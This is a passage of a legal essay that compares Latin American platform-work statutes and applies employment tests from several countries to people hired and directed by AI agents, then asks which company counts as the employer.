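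Under Chile's statute, dependent workers have an employment contract. The statute guarantees independent workers, who have no such contract, at least the hourly minimum wage plus 20% for time spent on services, and twelve consecutive hours offline in every twenty-four. The company may not punish them for refusing a job or staying disconnected. Rules for both groups include a ban on discrimination by automated systems and a right to see the personal data behind evaluations. Chilean workers have no express right to have a human review an automated decision.

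A worker counts as independent only if the company limits itself to coordinating contact between him and its users, although it may also set general terms for using the app. Courts can apply this test, but a company can put a great deal of control into its general terms. Meira and Mantilla-León object that the law contains no criteria for recognising subordination on a platform. In practice, a company can therefore label its workers independent and wait for them to sue.

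In Europe, penalties for refusing work were some of the best evidence that couriers were subordinate. A Chilean platform that obeys the ban on such penalties gives its independent workers more freedom but also removes evidence they could have used to claim employment. This may not be a bad exchange for them, since they can turn down a badly paid delivery without worrying about whether they will be offered the next one. But the platform still sets the price, and workers who cannot afford to refuse a delivery may gain little from the right to do so.

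### Mexico's income threshold

A Mexican reform that took effect in June 2025 added a chapter on digital platforms to the Federal Labour Law. Article 291-A covers subordinate, paid work that requires the worker's physical presence and that a person or company manages through a platform, "using information and communication technologies to exercise direction and supervision over the worker". Mexican judges therefore do not need a theory of algorithmic subordination to find that an app can direct people. The chapter does not cover someone who labels images at home, however closely the software monitors her, because the work does not require her physical presence.

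Article 291-C also requires platform workers to have net monthly earnings of at least one monthly minimum wage in Mexico City to count as subordinate. Those who earn less are independent, with some labour rights during the time they are actually working. The minimum wage in 2026 is 315.04 pesos a day, or about 9,580 pesos in an average month.

Suppose Lucía delivers meals by motorbike and earns 80 pesos, after expenses, for each hour she spends on deliveries. She needs roughly 120 such hours a month to reach the threshold. The app gives her the same instructions in June and July, but she is an employee in June, when she works 125 hours and makes 10,000 pesos, and independent in July, when she works 115 hours and makes 9,200.

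Under article 291-D, the employment relationship exists only during the time actually worked, which excludes waiting for an order. If Lucía waits one hour for every two hours of deliveries, she has to stay online for about 180 hours to complete 120, and her real return is about 53 pesos an hour. Meira and Mantilla-León count this definition of working time among the reform's main defects because it makes the worker bear the cost of slow demand.

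The threshold applies to net earnings, so the deduction for expenses also affects who reaches it. If expenses take 40% of what the platform pays, Lucía needs about 16,000 pesos in gross pay to reach the threshold. If the official deduction were 50%, she would need more than 19,000. The reform left the rules for calculating earnings to later regulation, so officials can move many workers above or below the threshold by changing the deduction percentage.

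The threshold rises with the minimum wage. In 2025 the daily rate was 278.80 pesos, or about 8,480 a month. A courier with net earnings of 9,000 pesos a month in both years was above the threshold in 2025 and below it in 2026. The increase, meant to protect low-paid workers, would have ended his status as an employee unless his platform also raised its rates.

Someone who earns 5,000 pesos a month from each of two platforms takes home more than the threshold, but if each company counts only what it pays her, neither is her employer. A platform could also deliberately spread orders among more couriers so that fewer of them reach the threshold. It would not need to dismiss anyone, and the couriers would find it hard to tell the policy from a month with few orders.

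A courier can check whether she meets the income threshold from her bank statements, without a judge having to weigh fourteen signs of employment. The threshold also spares companies from running a full employment relationship with a student who makes six deliveries a month. But income does not measure subordination. A person who earns little on a platform may be under just as much direction as a colleague who earns a lot, and may need the protection more. It would make more sense to use the threshold only for duties that are expensive to administer for occasional workers, and to apply the definition in article 291-A to the rest.

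### Colombia's delayed law and Argentina's bill

The platform rules in Colombia's Law 2466, a general labour reform passed in June 2025, cover only delivery platforms. The sector attracted so much attention there mainly because of Rappi, which started in Colombia. Couriers may work either as subordinate employees or as independent workers. For independent couriers, the platform must pay 60% of the health and pension contributions and the courier 40%. All couriers can ask for human review of automated decisions that affect their working conditions.

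Unlike Uruguay's statute, the Colombian law expressly reaffirms the primacy of facts. Meira and Mantilla-León nevertheless object that the platform makes the first choice by telling the courier which arrangement applies, and that the courier then has to challenge it.

The provisions on platforms have not yet helped couriers because they take effect twelve months after the government adopts the implementing regulations, which it had not done by May 2026. They could therefore not take effect before May 2027, almost two years after the law passed.

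In December 2025, Argentina's executive introduced a labour reform bill that took the opposite approach to Mexico's. It proposed a special regime for app-based passenger transport and delivery that classified workers as independent from the outset, despite objections from organisations that represent them. Of the nearly 28 bills introduced between 2019 and January 2026, one proposed a separate category with social security, and another proposed placing platform workers under the ordinary Employment Contract Law.

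A blanket classification of this kind would be the clearest rule in the region but also the least sensitive to how people work. It would treat a driver who sets his own hours and owns three cars the same as a courier who follows the app's instructions all day. A court that applies the primacy of facts would then have to decide whether a statute can override that principle, which is a harder question than whether a contract can.

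### Enforcement so far

There is little direct evidence of how companies classified their workers after these statutes. According to Meira and Mantilla-León, no public data show how many people in Latin America work on platforms, let alone under which contracts. The ILO estimates they cite put platform work at 1.7% of employment in Brazil in 2022 and 0.5% in Chile between 2021 and 2023. Shares this small are hard to track in general employment surveys, particularly when many people combine deliveries with another job.

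The two researchers conclude that companies have kept considerable freedom to decide their workers' status. Their study for Derechos Digitales, a digital-rights organisation, reviews laws and literature but not couriers' contracts, so it cannot show how many workers are classified as independent. They give good reasons to expect that most will be, since the company drafts the contract and saves money by classifying them that way.

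There are some signs of enforcement. In March 2025 Chile's labour inspectorate began nationwide inspections of delivery apps after an accusation from the country's main union federation. In July 2025 Uruguay issued a decree with more detail on payment and limits on working hours. But the statutes mostly leave open who should examine the algorithms and with what expertise. The Chilean law lets the authorities ask companies to explain how their algorithms work, but an explanation is useful only if an inspector can tell whether it is true. None of the four laws provides for training inspectors or for independent audits.

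This matters for employment status as well as transparency, because much of the evidence of control is in the platform's records. If inspectors cannot obtain or understand those records, the choice of contract stands in practice, even where the law allows a challenge.

### Whether to have a separate category

The main argument for a distinct set of rules for independent platform workers is that it protects them sooner. A courier in Chile is entitled to twelve hours offline and to minimum pay for his deliveries without first winning a lawsuit. In Brazil, thousands of claimants are waiting for a Supreme Court decision that has already been postponed twice in one year. Legislators can also give independent workers some protection without deciding whether they are employees, which makes such laws easier to pass.

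Informality strengthens the argument, because about half of Latin America's workers had informal jobs in 2022, by the ILO's count, and get few of the rights that employees have on paper. Platforms keep electronic records of every job and payment, so collecting contributions from them could be easier than collecting from a street stall or a small building firm. Couriers may benefit more from a modest duty that companies actually perform than from a generous one that companies fight in court for years.

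Some workers also want to stay independent. In Mexico many resisted the reform because they feared losing their flexibility. Meira and Mantilla-León attribute this to disinformation campaigns by the companies, which presented labour rights as incompatible with flexible work. The companies exaggerated the conflict, since employees can also have flexible hours. But not every objection is propaganda, because a driver who combines two apps with another job has good reason to worry about fixed shifts.

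The case against these statutes depends largely on who chooses the worker's category. If the company does, a worker whom a court would have recognised as an employee may get fewer rights, and the statute makes that look normal. Uruguay is the most worrying example because its courts had already been recognising platform workers as employees. Its statute gave new rights to people who might otherwise have had none, but it also gave companies a better argument for withholding full employee rights.

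A separate category does not end disputes over who is an employee and who is independent. Chile, for example, still uses its existing test to decide. Workers wrongly classified as independent lose less under such a category, so fewer of them will think it worth suing, which makes misclassification less risky for the company.

These objections are much weaker against rights that apply to everyone. Uruguay requires companies to explain significant automated decisions to both employees and self-employed workers, so a company can't avoid that duty by calling its workers self-employed. The same is true of Chile's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Neither rule needs a new category of worker, and a legislature could adopt both while employment status still depended on the facts of each case. Pay, dismissal and social security are harder to handle this way, because their costs give companies a reason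 to prefer contractors. Colombia's division of contributions narrows the cost gap for social security. If the overall gap became small enough, companies would have much less reason to fight over the label, although independent couriers would still lack an employee's protection against dismissal.

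## Applying the tests to an AI agent's orders, monitoring and sanctions

No court appears to have decided whether someone who takes orders from an AI agent is an employee, and lawyers treat the question as open. In *AI is hiring*, Mixon (2026) imagines an agent that sends a gig worker to photograph equipment in a warehouse. The worker breaks an ankle there, and Mixon asks who the employer is. Judges in such a case will probably start from the platform rulings, most of which depended on the three powers in the French test: giving orders, checking the work and punishing breaches.

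Suppose a company that manages rental flats puts an AI agent in charge of inspecting the empty ones. The agent finds people online and pays them per visit. Marta makes 25 visits a week. On each visit, she runs the taps, photographs the meters and answers the agent's messages. When she refuses visits, the agent offers her fewer the next week. Theo photographs one broken window for 40 dollars and never hears from the agent again. Both signed up as contractors. Assume for now that if either has an employer, it is the company.

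### Orders written for one worker

Platforms have often argued that their rules are too general to be orders. In the 2020 French case, Uber told the Cour de cassation that its drivers received no personalised instructions and that its basic rules only required politeness, safety and respect for the law. The court rejected this argument, though it was not absurd, since a code of conduct for thousands of drivers can look like the standards a franchisor sets for its franchisees.

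A deployer could not easily say the same about an AI agent. At 10.40 the agent messages Marta to check the boiler before the bathroom, because the plumber is due at eleven. The message concerns one person on one morning, and a human supervisor could have sent it word for word.

Customers give instructions too, so a court has to look at what the messages are about. In *9 AZR 102/20* (2020), the German case about photo errands, the Bundesarbeitsgericht distinguished a customer's instructions, which typically concern the thing and the result, from an employer's, which concern the person and the process and can include advice on how to proceed and attempts to motivate the worker. For example, "The meter reading must be legible" is a customer's instruction, while "Start on the top floor, you're quicker that way" is an employer's. On this view, even a cheerful note telling Marta that she is two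 visits short of her best week would be some evidence of employment.

JURIST argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a task, the stronger the case for employment, and that few things are as exact as "a machine that cannot make exceptions". The first point is broadly right for simple work, although an architect can give a builder exact drawings without becoming the builder's employer. The second is truer of older software than of language models. Luna, the agent that manages Andon Market, overlooked an employee's lateness for months, and an agent that learns that Marta's bus has broken down can move her visit to the afternoon. This flexibility does not weaken the case for subordination, because deciding when to make exceptions is part of a manager's job.

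The timing of instructions matters more in France. The Cour de cassation's *Chambre criminelle, 5 avril 2022, 20-81.775* concerned "clicwalkers", people who used an app to photograph shop displays or report prices in return for gift points or small payments. An appeal court had convicted the company and its director of concealing employment, and fined the company 50,000 euros and the director 5,000 euros. The appeal court relied on the company's very precise instructions, its checks on the finished work and its refusal to pay for rejected missions.

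The Cour de cassation overturned the convictions. Clicwalkers could abandon a mission halfway through, and during the mission the company gave them no instructions and had no power to check on them or punish them. The company could inspect the result afterwards and refuse to pay for work that did not match the description, but that did not make the Clicwalkers subordinate.

These errands closely resemble those in the German case, which the worker won. The amount of work may explain part of the difference in outcome. The German claimant earned about 1,750 euros a month, while the French prosecution concerned 28 people who had each received more than 600 euros in 2015 or 2016. But the courts also reasoned differently about instructions fixed in advance. The German judges held that a few requirements can remove almost all freedom from simple work, even when the client writes them into the contract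 beforehand. The French judges gave a detailed task description much less weight.

In France, then, an agent that writes a thorough description and sends no further messages creates less risk for its deployer than one that writes a vague description and corrects the worker by message. Many deployers will want the second kind, because a language model can handle problems as they come up, which is one of its main advantages over an app with fixed screens. The orders AI agents give will therefore probably make subordination easier to establish in most cases.

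Lee describes an extreme version in which an agent sends instructions for each small step to a worker's augmented-reality glasses, such as to turn a valve by exactly 45 degrees. Some warehouses already guide staff from shelf to shelf with arrows on a display. Lee's scenario of an agent that hires strangers and directs them this way is still hypothetical, but a worker in that position would have no choice over how to do the work.

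A cautious company might tell its agent never to instruct anyone on method and to treat everyone as independent. If the agent complies, the work has changed, as it did at Uber in France. But if the agent still tells Marta which room to inspect first, the company's instruction is only a label, like the word "contractor" in her agreement.

### Checking the work as it happens

Location tracking was important evidence against platforms. Uber said that it tracked drivers only to find the nearest one, protect passengers and calculate fares. According to Uber's arguments to the Cour de cassation, the Paris appeal court had found that tracking established control whatever the reason for it.

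An AI agent can track people too, but it can also interpret what they send. On RentAHuman, according to Built In, the agent reviews the worker's time-stamped or location-tagged photo before payment. The only check on Theo's errand is the agent's review of his photos, which is much like a customer inspecting a repaired shoe before paying. Under the clicwalker ruling, such a check is compatible with self-employment.

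The agent checks Marta's work while she is doing it. It asks for a photo when she arrives, sees from the next one that she has skipped the kitchen, and sends her back. An agent can check every photo within seconds, whereas a human manager with forty inspectors could not keep up and would probably check a sample at the end of the day. An agent can also ask a courier why he has stopped, which a delivery platform's location and time data do not show.

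It is less clear what follows if an agent can check at any time but seldom does. An unused power still counts under the French formula, but almost everyone who hires a decorator could message the decorator every ten minutes. A sensible test seems to be whether the worker loses anything by not answering. If Marta gets fewer visits because she replies slowly, the agent has a power to supervise her, but if she can leave her phone in her bag until she has finished and lose nothing, it only has a way of contacting her.

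This kind of monitoring also leaves evidence that workers can use. A courier seldom sees the data behind a ranking, but Marta has the messages on her phone, unless the service deletes them, so she should be able to prove orders and checks more easily than most platform workers. A union would find it harder to get a ruling for all forty inspectors, because the agent writes to each of them differently and may supervise some much more closely than others.

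### Excuses, threats and lost offers

Take Eat Easy gave couriers strikes under a published scale, so a courier who lost his bonus could identify the rule that applied. An AI agent may have no such scale. When Marta cancels because her child is ill, the agent decides whether the reason is good enough, whether to ask for proof and whether to count the cancellation against her next week.

Judging a worker's excuse for cancelling makes the agent's conduct look more like an employer's. A customer whose decorator cancels can wait or find someone else, but does not normally judge the excuse. Someone who demands reasons, weighs them and warns of consequences is disciplining a subordinate. A written threat is useful evidence even if the agent never carries it out, because it suggests a power to punish.

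Withheld pay is weaker evidence, because any customer can refuse to pay for work that doesn't match the order. Outright cheating doesn't prove much about status either. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* describes hirers on RentAHuman who engage a worker and then disappear. They can close the task without formally assigning it, which leaves the worker with no payment and no recourse. The worker has a serious grievance, but a dishonest customer could do the same to a business. If the agent cut Marta's fee for arriving late at a flat that she then inspected properly, the deduction would be much closer to a disciplinary fine.

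Quietly offering less work is probably the most likely sanction, and it is also the hardest to prove. Suppose Marta refuses four visits one week and is offered only fifteen the next. The company says that fewer flats were empty. A court could ask a platform for its ranking formula, but the agent may not have one. It may have only a note in its memory that Marta is unreliable on Fridays, or no note at all. As with Luna, the agent's explanation would be weak evidence.

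If the company has kept the model, its instructions and the message history, an expert could in principle get better evidence of whether Marta's refusals affected the number of visits the agent offers. The expert would run the agent many times with the refusals in the record and many times without them, then compare the number of visits offered. Nobody can do this with a human manager. If the company has switched models or deleted the history, the test would not work, and the outcome might depend on which side has the burden of proof.

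De Stefano (2026) argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that the Convention's rules on suspending accounts can also cover hidden downgrading and blocked access to tasks, which may do more lasting damage than a formal suspension. He assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and the article he relies on does not mention such measures. He is right about their effect, though, because Marta loses the fees for ten visits whether or not the agent announces a penalty.

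An agent's decision to stop using a worker may also fail to end the employment relationship. In the German case, the company had ended the work by email. German law requires signed, written notice to end an employment contract and expressly excludes electronic forms. The Bundesarbeitsgericht therefore held that the job had continued and that the company in principle owed the claimant pay for the three later months covered by his claim. If Marta were an employee in Germany and an agent dismissed her by chat message, the company could owe her wages for visits she never made.

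### Twenty-five visits a week and a single errand

To compare the two workers under six national tests, assume that Marta does the visits herself, has no other clients and accepts the fee the agent sets. Each visit takes about 45 minutes including travel, so she works nearly nineteen hours a week, close to the German claimant's twenty. Theo receives a written description, takes his photos when he likes and can stop halfway without penalty.

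Every result in the table is a prediction, since none of these countries has a known ruling on an AI agent. The last column shows which results are closely based on an existing ruling or statute and which need more inference.

| Country | Marta, 25 visits a week | Theo, one 40-dollar errand | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Probably an employee: simple work, detailed instructions and pressure to keep accepting visits | Not an employee: nothing draws him into continuous work | Marta: close to the photo-errand ruling. Theo: inference from its reasoning |
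| France | Probably an employee: the agent directs and checks her during visits and penalises refusals | Not an employee: the agent only checks the result | Marta: inference. Theo: close to the clicwalker ruling |
| Spain | Probably an employee: the company sets the price, owns the result and controls access to work | Probably not: he has no place in the company's organisation | Marta: inference from the Glovo ruling. Theo: inference |
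| Netherlands | More likely than not an employee, though a real business of her own could change that | Probably not: very short work and no place in the organisation | Both: inference from the nine Deliveroo points |
| Brazil | Meets the labour code's conditions on their wording, but the Supreme Court may decide otherwise | Not an employee: the work is occasional | Marta: inference, with the law unsettled. Theo: follows from article 3 |
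| Mexico | Subordinate in months when she earns enough, if the platform chapter applies | Independent under that chapter: he earns far too little | Income rule: statute. Whether it covers the agent: inference |

Marta's German case is stronger than the claimant's in one respect, because she lost work within a week of her refusals, while he kept his level on the platform even after long breaks. It is weaker in another, because the court relied on the level system and said it was not enough that the same people happened to keep accepting work voluntarily. Heinrich Kiel, the presiding judge, later called the app's design an essential element of the decision. An agent that goes back to whoever did well last week has no comparable system, though in Marta's case the lost offers have a similar effect.

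Thüsing (2021) criticizes the German ruling in *Der „gelenkte“ Arbeitnehmer*, arguing that the court redefined the concept of an employee and that this could have far-reaching consequences. If he is right, later judges may limit the decision to platforms with elaborate incentive schemes.

In France, Marta falls between the Take Eat Easy courier, who won, and the clicwalkers. According to Ranc, the Uber drivers who lost in July 2025 could build up their own clientele, and their activity rose and fell, which suggested that they were not permanently connected to the platform. Marta, by contrast, has a steady 25 visits and no other clients. If the agent stopped messaging her during visits and took no action over her refusals, the French result could easily change, while she might still have a reasonable case in Germany.

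Under Mexico's income threshold, a sanction that helps to prove a worker's subordination can also end her status as a subordinate worker. Suppose Marta earns 100 pesos a visit after expenses. At 25 visits a week she makes about 10,830 pesos a month, above the 2026 threshold of roughly 9,580. If the agent punishes her refusals by cutting her to 20 visits, she makes about 8,670 and falls below it. If the platform chapter does not cover the company, she would have to rely on Mexico's ordinary labour law, which has no such threshold.

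Theo is probably not an employee in any of the six countries, so the objection that errands are one-off jobs holds in his case. But a short job can still be employment. A waiter hired for one wedding, for example, may work under instructions all evening. If the agent had guided Theo by live video for forty minutes, told him where to stand and threatened to stop his pay if he left, he would have an arguable case in France that he was an employee, although it would hardly be worth bringing.

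The objection is much weaker in Marta's case. The Bundesarbeitsgericht treated the photo errands as one continuing job and asked whether the company could plan as reliably as if it had its own staff. An agent that arranges next week's inspections around Marta, based on which buildings she can get into, is planning in that way.

AI agents could also make one-off work more common. JURIST warns that an agent could split one goal into hundreds of harmless-looking errands for different people, so that nobody realises they are helping to stalk someone. A company could use the same method to avoid having employees. A human dispatcher would find it tedious to brief 25 newcomers every week, but an agent can do it cheaply. None of the 25 would have much of a claim under these tests, even though the company gets the same flats inspected. The company would lose Marta's experience, so the method suits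 window photographs better than work that people improve at with practice.

### Several clients and room to bargain

If Marta's 25 visits came from ten agents run by ten unrelated companies, she would look much more like a business. Drivers' freedom to work elsewhere helped Uber in Amsterdam and France, though the Portuguese judges gave it little weight. One of the companies could still be Marta's employer for 15 of the visits if it assigned them, directed them closely and penalised refusals, whatever she did for the other nine companies.

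A court should also count a worker's clients by deployer rather than by agent. One installation on RentAHuman can create several identities, so five apparent clients may be one company with five accounts. Payment records would show this more reliably than the names on the messages.

Bargaining may give companies that deploy AI agents a stronger argument against employee status than it gave platforms. A delivery app shows the courier a price, which he can usually only accept or refuse, whereas an agent can negotiate. If Marta asks for two dollars more because a building has no lift and the agent agrees, the company can say that it deals with her as one business deals with another. Real bargaining of this kind should count in the company's favour.

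The messages between Marta and the agent would show whether she could really negotiate her fee. Suppose she made forty counter-offers over three months. If the agent accepted thirty and kept offering her the same number of visits, she had some power over her price. If it accepted two and offered her less work after each attempt, the price was effectively fixed. Negotiating the fee is also only part of independence, since employees negotiate their pay too. The agent could concede the two dollars and still tell Marta which room to inspect first. De Stefano looks at whether workers can negotiate the price, build up their own clients, decide how to work and find work independently of the platform.

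### Orders nobody intended

A company might also argue that it only told the agent to keep the flats inspected, and that it never decided Marta should start with the boiler, answer within five minutes or lose visits for refusing.

*Acting with AI* (2026), a study of who is liable for harm caused by AI agents, compares the relationship between user and agent to independent contracting because the user specifies only the result. Under the control test in American agency law, a person who directs how the work is done is an employer, while one who specifies only the result is dealing with an independent contractor. Someone who tells an AI agent to "arrange a speaking slot" chooses neither the people it contacts nor the terms it proposes.

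That comparison concerns the relationship between the user and the agent, but Marta's status depends on her relationship with whoever directs her. If the company had hired a human contractor to run the inspections, and he had told her what to do all day, he could have been her employer. An AI agent cannot be her employer because it has no legal personality. Applying the comparison to Marta would leave her under close direction with no employer, which is a good reason to doubt that it fits her case.

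In most of these tests, subordination does not depend on what the company intended, although the objection assumes that it does. JURIST is right that an unforeseen instruction causes difficulty for criminal law, which generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and for civil liability, which often depends on foreseeability. But a court does not need to find a company at fault to decide that it is an employer. A company can sincerely believe that it has only contractors and still be an employer, just as the Paris court could find that Uber controlled its drivers without asking why it tracked them.

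This reply is a little less secure under German law. The Bundesarbeitsgericht observed that the company had used its incentives deliberately and that its managing director had called the level system the "gamification" part of the app. Suppose the property company's agent, rather than anyone at the company, devises a reward that gives first choice of nearby flats to anyone who completes twenty visits. The better view is that the company organised the work when it let the agent choose, pay and reward people, and it certainly benefits from the steady workforce, but the judgment leaves room to argue otherwise.

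Lack of intention should matter more when an order is an isolated mistake. If the agent once told Marta to climb onto a roof and staff cancelled the instruction the same day, the message is poor evidence of how the company normally has its flats inspected. Weekly instructions that staff could have read and stopped are stronger evidence. Failing to open the logs should not help the company, because the companies that supervised their agents least would then have the best defence.

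### No human giving the orders

The last objection is that subordination means submitting to another person's authority, and nobody at the company exercises any over Marta, who has never spoken to a human there.

The tests depend on whether someone has the power to command, and it makes little difference whether a person or a machine delivers the command. Brazil's labour code expressly treats command by computer as equivalent to command in person. The German judges found that the errand app was designed to allocate tasks to trained workers automatically, so the company could steer people without a dispatcher. De Stefano similarly reads article 9 of the ILO Convention as covering control, monitoring and discipline through digital systems in place of direct supervision. Whether the Convention applies to a company that uses an agent to hire for itself is a separate question.

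Opinions differ on whether this stretches the old tests. Thüsing thinks the German court changed the definition. The Cour de cassation wrote in its note on the 2020 Uber decision that it had not changed the case law it had followed since 1996. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, who studies algorithmic management, takes a similar view of the gig economy in the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*. He sees nothing legally new in disguising staff as self-employed, which employers have long done, but he thinks the degree of control that apps made possible was new.

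AI agents remove managers further from decisions than apps do, because somebody at the company at least chose the app's rules. De Stefano argued in 2025 that such systems can disempower managers as well as workers. The property company's managers may be unable to explain why Marta lost her Friday visits, which makes them poor witnesses but does not mean the company lacks power over her.

The agent's instructions matter to Marta because the company has given it a budget, access to the flats and influence over who gets the next visit. If the company withdrew these, she could ignore the same messages.

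## Who is the employer when software gives the orders

Marta's claim to be an employee rested on the assumption that her employer, if she had one, was the property company. That assumption is safe when one company deploys the agent, pays the workers and uses their work. But a marketplace may have found Marta and may hold her fees, a landlord may be paying for the inspections, and another company built the model that writes her instructions. If she asks for unpaid wages, each of them has a reason to say that someone else is responsible.

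### Why the agent cannot be the employer

An employer has to be a person in law, either a human being or an organisation such as a company, because an employer makes contracts, owns money and answers claims in court. An AI agent can do none of these in its own right. The $100,000 that Luna managed at Andon Market belonged to Andon Labs, and a court that ordered Luna to pay an assistant's wages would find no property of Luna's to seize. Likewise, some person owns the money in an agent's digital-currency wallet, even if it is hard to find out who.

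According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI systems legal personhood, declare them non-conscious or contain related rules. Four of the bills have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises such laws as premature because they close the question permanently. The laws change little for workers, since an AI system could not be an employer in those states before.

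The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from legal personhood and, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition*, from having legal rights as managers. If it passed, a court might have to decide whether "manager" means only a company officer or also covers software that draws up a rota.

A company run by an agent could employ Marta, because the company is a legal person. JURIST describes a 1986 thought experiment by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who imagined a corporation that replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back its own shares until it has no owners. He argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this. Marta's employer would be the company, not the software, and her practical worry would be whether the company had any money.

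### The electronic person

In a February resolution, the European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. The proposal did not cover wages, but an entity that can owe compensation could presumably also owe a salary. The resolution accepted that for the time being a human had to be responsible. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) reports that Mady Delvaux, who led the initiative, said it aimed to start a discussion about liability, not to present electronic personality as the best solution.

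Marta might welcome an electronic employer if it came with other items on the Parliament's list, which included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register linking each robot to its fund. She would then have a named defendant with money to pay a claim. But those benefits would come from the register and the insurance, and a legislature could require both from deployers without making the agent a person.

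Experts in robotics, law and ethics opposed legal personality for robots in a 2018 open letter to the Commission. They called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and complained that science fiction had distorted the Parliament's view of robots (Euronews, 2018). They also argued that neither a human being's legal status nor a company's suits a machine. A robot with a human being's status might claim human rights, which the signatories thought would contradict the European Convention on Human Rights (RENFORCE Blog, *Legal Status of Robots*, 2018). A company's status would not fit because it implies that people stand behind the company to represent and direct it (quoted in UP' Magazine).

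The signatories' complaint about science fiction is less convincing now that AI agents hire staff and run shops. Their point about companies does not depend on how capable the software is, although Dan-Cohen's thought experiment suggests that corporate law may require fewer people than they assumed.

By October 2020 the European Parliament had changed its mind about legal personality for AI systems. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) called such personality unnecessary, since the harm these systems cause is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, a blog post from the Brussels university VUB, argues that rejecting legal personality was a mistake and that the Parliament was merely patching existing law.

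More recent objections are economic. Claudio Zucca, in a paper featured in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could split one activity among many of them, each with very little capital. Suppose the property company set up forty electronic persons with $200 each, one for every inspector. Marta's $5,000 wage claim would then be against an entity that could pay 4% of it. The owner could also exploit exemptions for small employers. The main American statute against job discrimination applies only to employers with at least fifteen employees. Each electronic person would have one, so the statute would not apply unless a court treated the forty as a single business.

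If software could be a legal person, it might also be unclear which piece of software was the employer. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose personhood for AI systems and describe the most advanced ones as increasingly like swarms. If thirty copies of one model wrote Marta's messages, nobody could say which copy employed her.

### Whose contract it is

If an agent agrees terms with a worker but cannot be a party to the contract, the law has to attribute its messages to someone who can. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting for this purpose in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law takes effect only in states that enact it.

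Under article 5, Theo's contract for the $40 errand is not invalid merely because no human reviewed the offer. Article 7 attributes the offer to a person. If the parties agreed on a procedure for this, perhaps by accepting a marketplace's rules, that procedure applies. Otherwise the offer is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to the guide, this means the person with the strongest link to the act, judged objectively. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters, who benefited, what the contract was for, and what is usual in the trade or between the parties.

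The company cannot disown the offer just because it did not know what the agent was doing or did not expect the offer. If it had thought that such errands cost $20, it would still owe Theo $40. An optional article protects the company against more extreme errors. Theo could not rely on an offer of $40,000 for a photograph of a window if the company could not reasonably have expected the agent to make it and he should have realised this.

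These rules identify the person behind a message, but not necessarily the employer. UNCITRAL's guide separates attribution from liability and leaves the legal consequences to other law. The Model Law also does not override mandatory rules, including those that protect consumers "or other weaker parties". Even if a marketplace's terms attribute every message from the agent to a shell company, a labour court that applies the primacy of facts could therefore still find that the property company employs Marta. Under Article 10, a party also does not normally escape the consequences of breaking a rule just because it used an automated system.

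### The deployer and the other candidates

The deployer is usually the strongest candidate for employer, because it gives the agent its power over workers. A company that used a human manager in this way would employ the people he supervised, assuming they were employees at all. It is hard to see why replacing the manager with software should change who the employer is.

A marketplace also has some real powers, such as RentAHuman's control over disputed payments and accounts. Unlike Uber, though, it does not set the price of an ordinary errand. If it began to set prices, or to rank people by how often they accept errands, it would move closer to Uber's position, whoever wrote the instructions.

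The client who receives the work is often just a customer. A landlord who pays the property company for monthly reports benefits from Marta's visits but does not tell her which room to inspect. In the German photo-errand case, the company that organised the errands was the employer, even though the photographs were for the brands. A client could plausibly be the employer when it directs the workers itself, as businesses commonly do with temporary staff.

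The developer of management software influences every order it gives without knowing about any particular one. *Commodified, Outsourced Authority* (Molè, 2024) argues that companies selling such software share part of the employer's authority, and calls the product a "boss-as-a-service". Molè found more than 400 products by searching for "workforce management" on Amazon's marketplace for business software. One of his examples, Cogito Dialog, assesses call-centre workers' tone of voice. Its maker decides what data it collects and how it evaluates people, and an employer may act on the results without fully understanding them.

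Molè accepts that the employer keeps responsibility for employment decisions, and that seems right for most software that directs workers. The software maker does not normally hire or pay the call-centre staff, and it may sell the same tool to hundreds of businesses. The case for treating a vendor as an employer would be stronger if it ran the agent day to day, saw each worker's file and in practice chose whom to dismiss. But a human-resources firm that did the same by telephone would raise the same difficulty, so the problem is not unique to AI.

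### An employer defined by functions

Looking for the best candidate assumes that there is only one employer. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, then writing as Jeremias Prassl, rejected this assumption in *The Concept of the Employer* (2015). He divided the employer's role into five functions:

- hiring workers and ending their employment;
- receiving their work and what it produces;
- providing work and pay;
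- managing the business internally, including what workers do and how they do it;
- dealing with the outside market, with a chance of profit and a risk of loss.

Whoever plays the decisive role in an employer function should bear the duties that match it. If one company chooses whom to dismiss and another sets and pays the wages, the first should answer for unfair dismissal and the second for underpayment. If one company performs all five functions, the result is the same as under the traditional view.

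Adams-Prassl's later paper, *What if Your Boss Was an Algorithm?*, describes how AI is becoming part of most of these functions, from hiring to daily monitoring. The functional view handles this fairly well because it depends on what each company does, not on who signed the contract. When an agent performs a function, the matching duty falls on whoever controls that part of the agent's work. A vendor is also most likely to owe some of an employer's duties under this view, since it might control only dismissals.

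Dividing the duties makes them harder for workers to enforce. A dismissal might result from a vendor's score, a client's complaint and a message from the deployer's agent, and each company could argue that another's part was decisive. Marta would have to sue several companies to be sure of suing the right one. A rule that made them all liable to her, and left them to divide the compensation among themselves, would avoid this, but would sometimes make a company pay for a decision it had little to do with.

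Courts have not adopted Adams-Prassl's theory as a general rule, although some rulings come close. In the AFMB case (2020), the EU's Court of Justice had to decide which company employed a group of lorry drivers for social security purposes. A Cypriot company had signed their contracts, but they drove for Dutch hauliers. The court held that the employer was the company that, in practice, had authority over the drivers, bore their wage costs and had the power to dismiss them. The same reasoning would apply, at least in social security law, if an AI agent signed up workers in the name of a foreign subsidiary.

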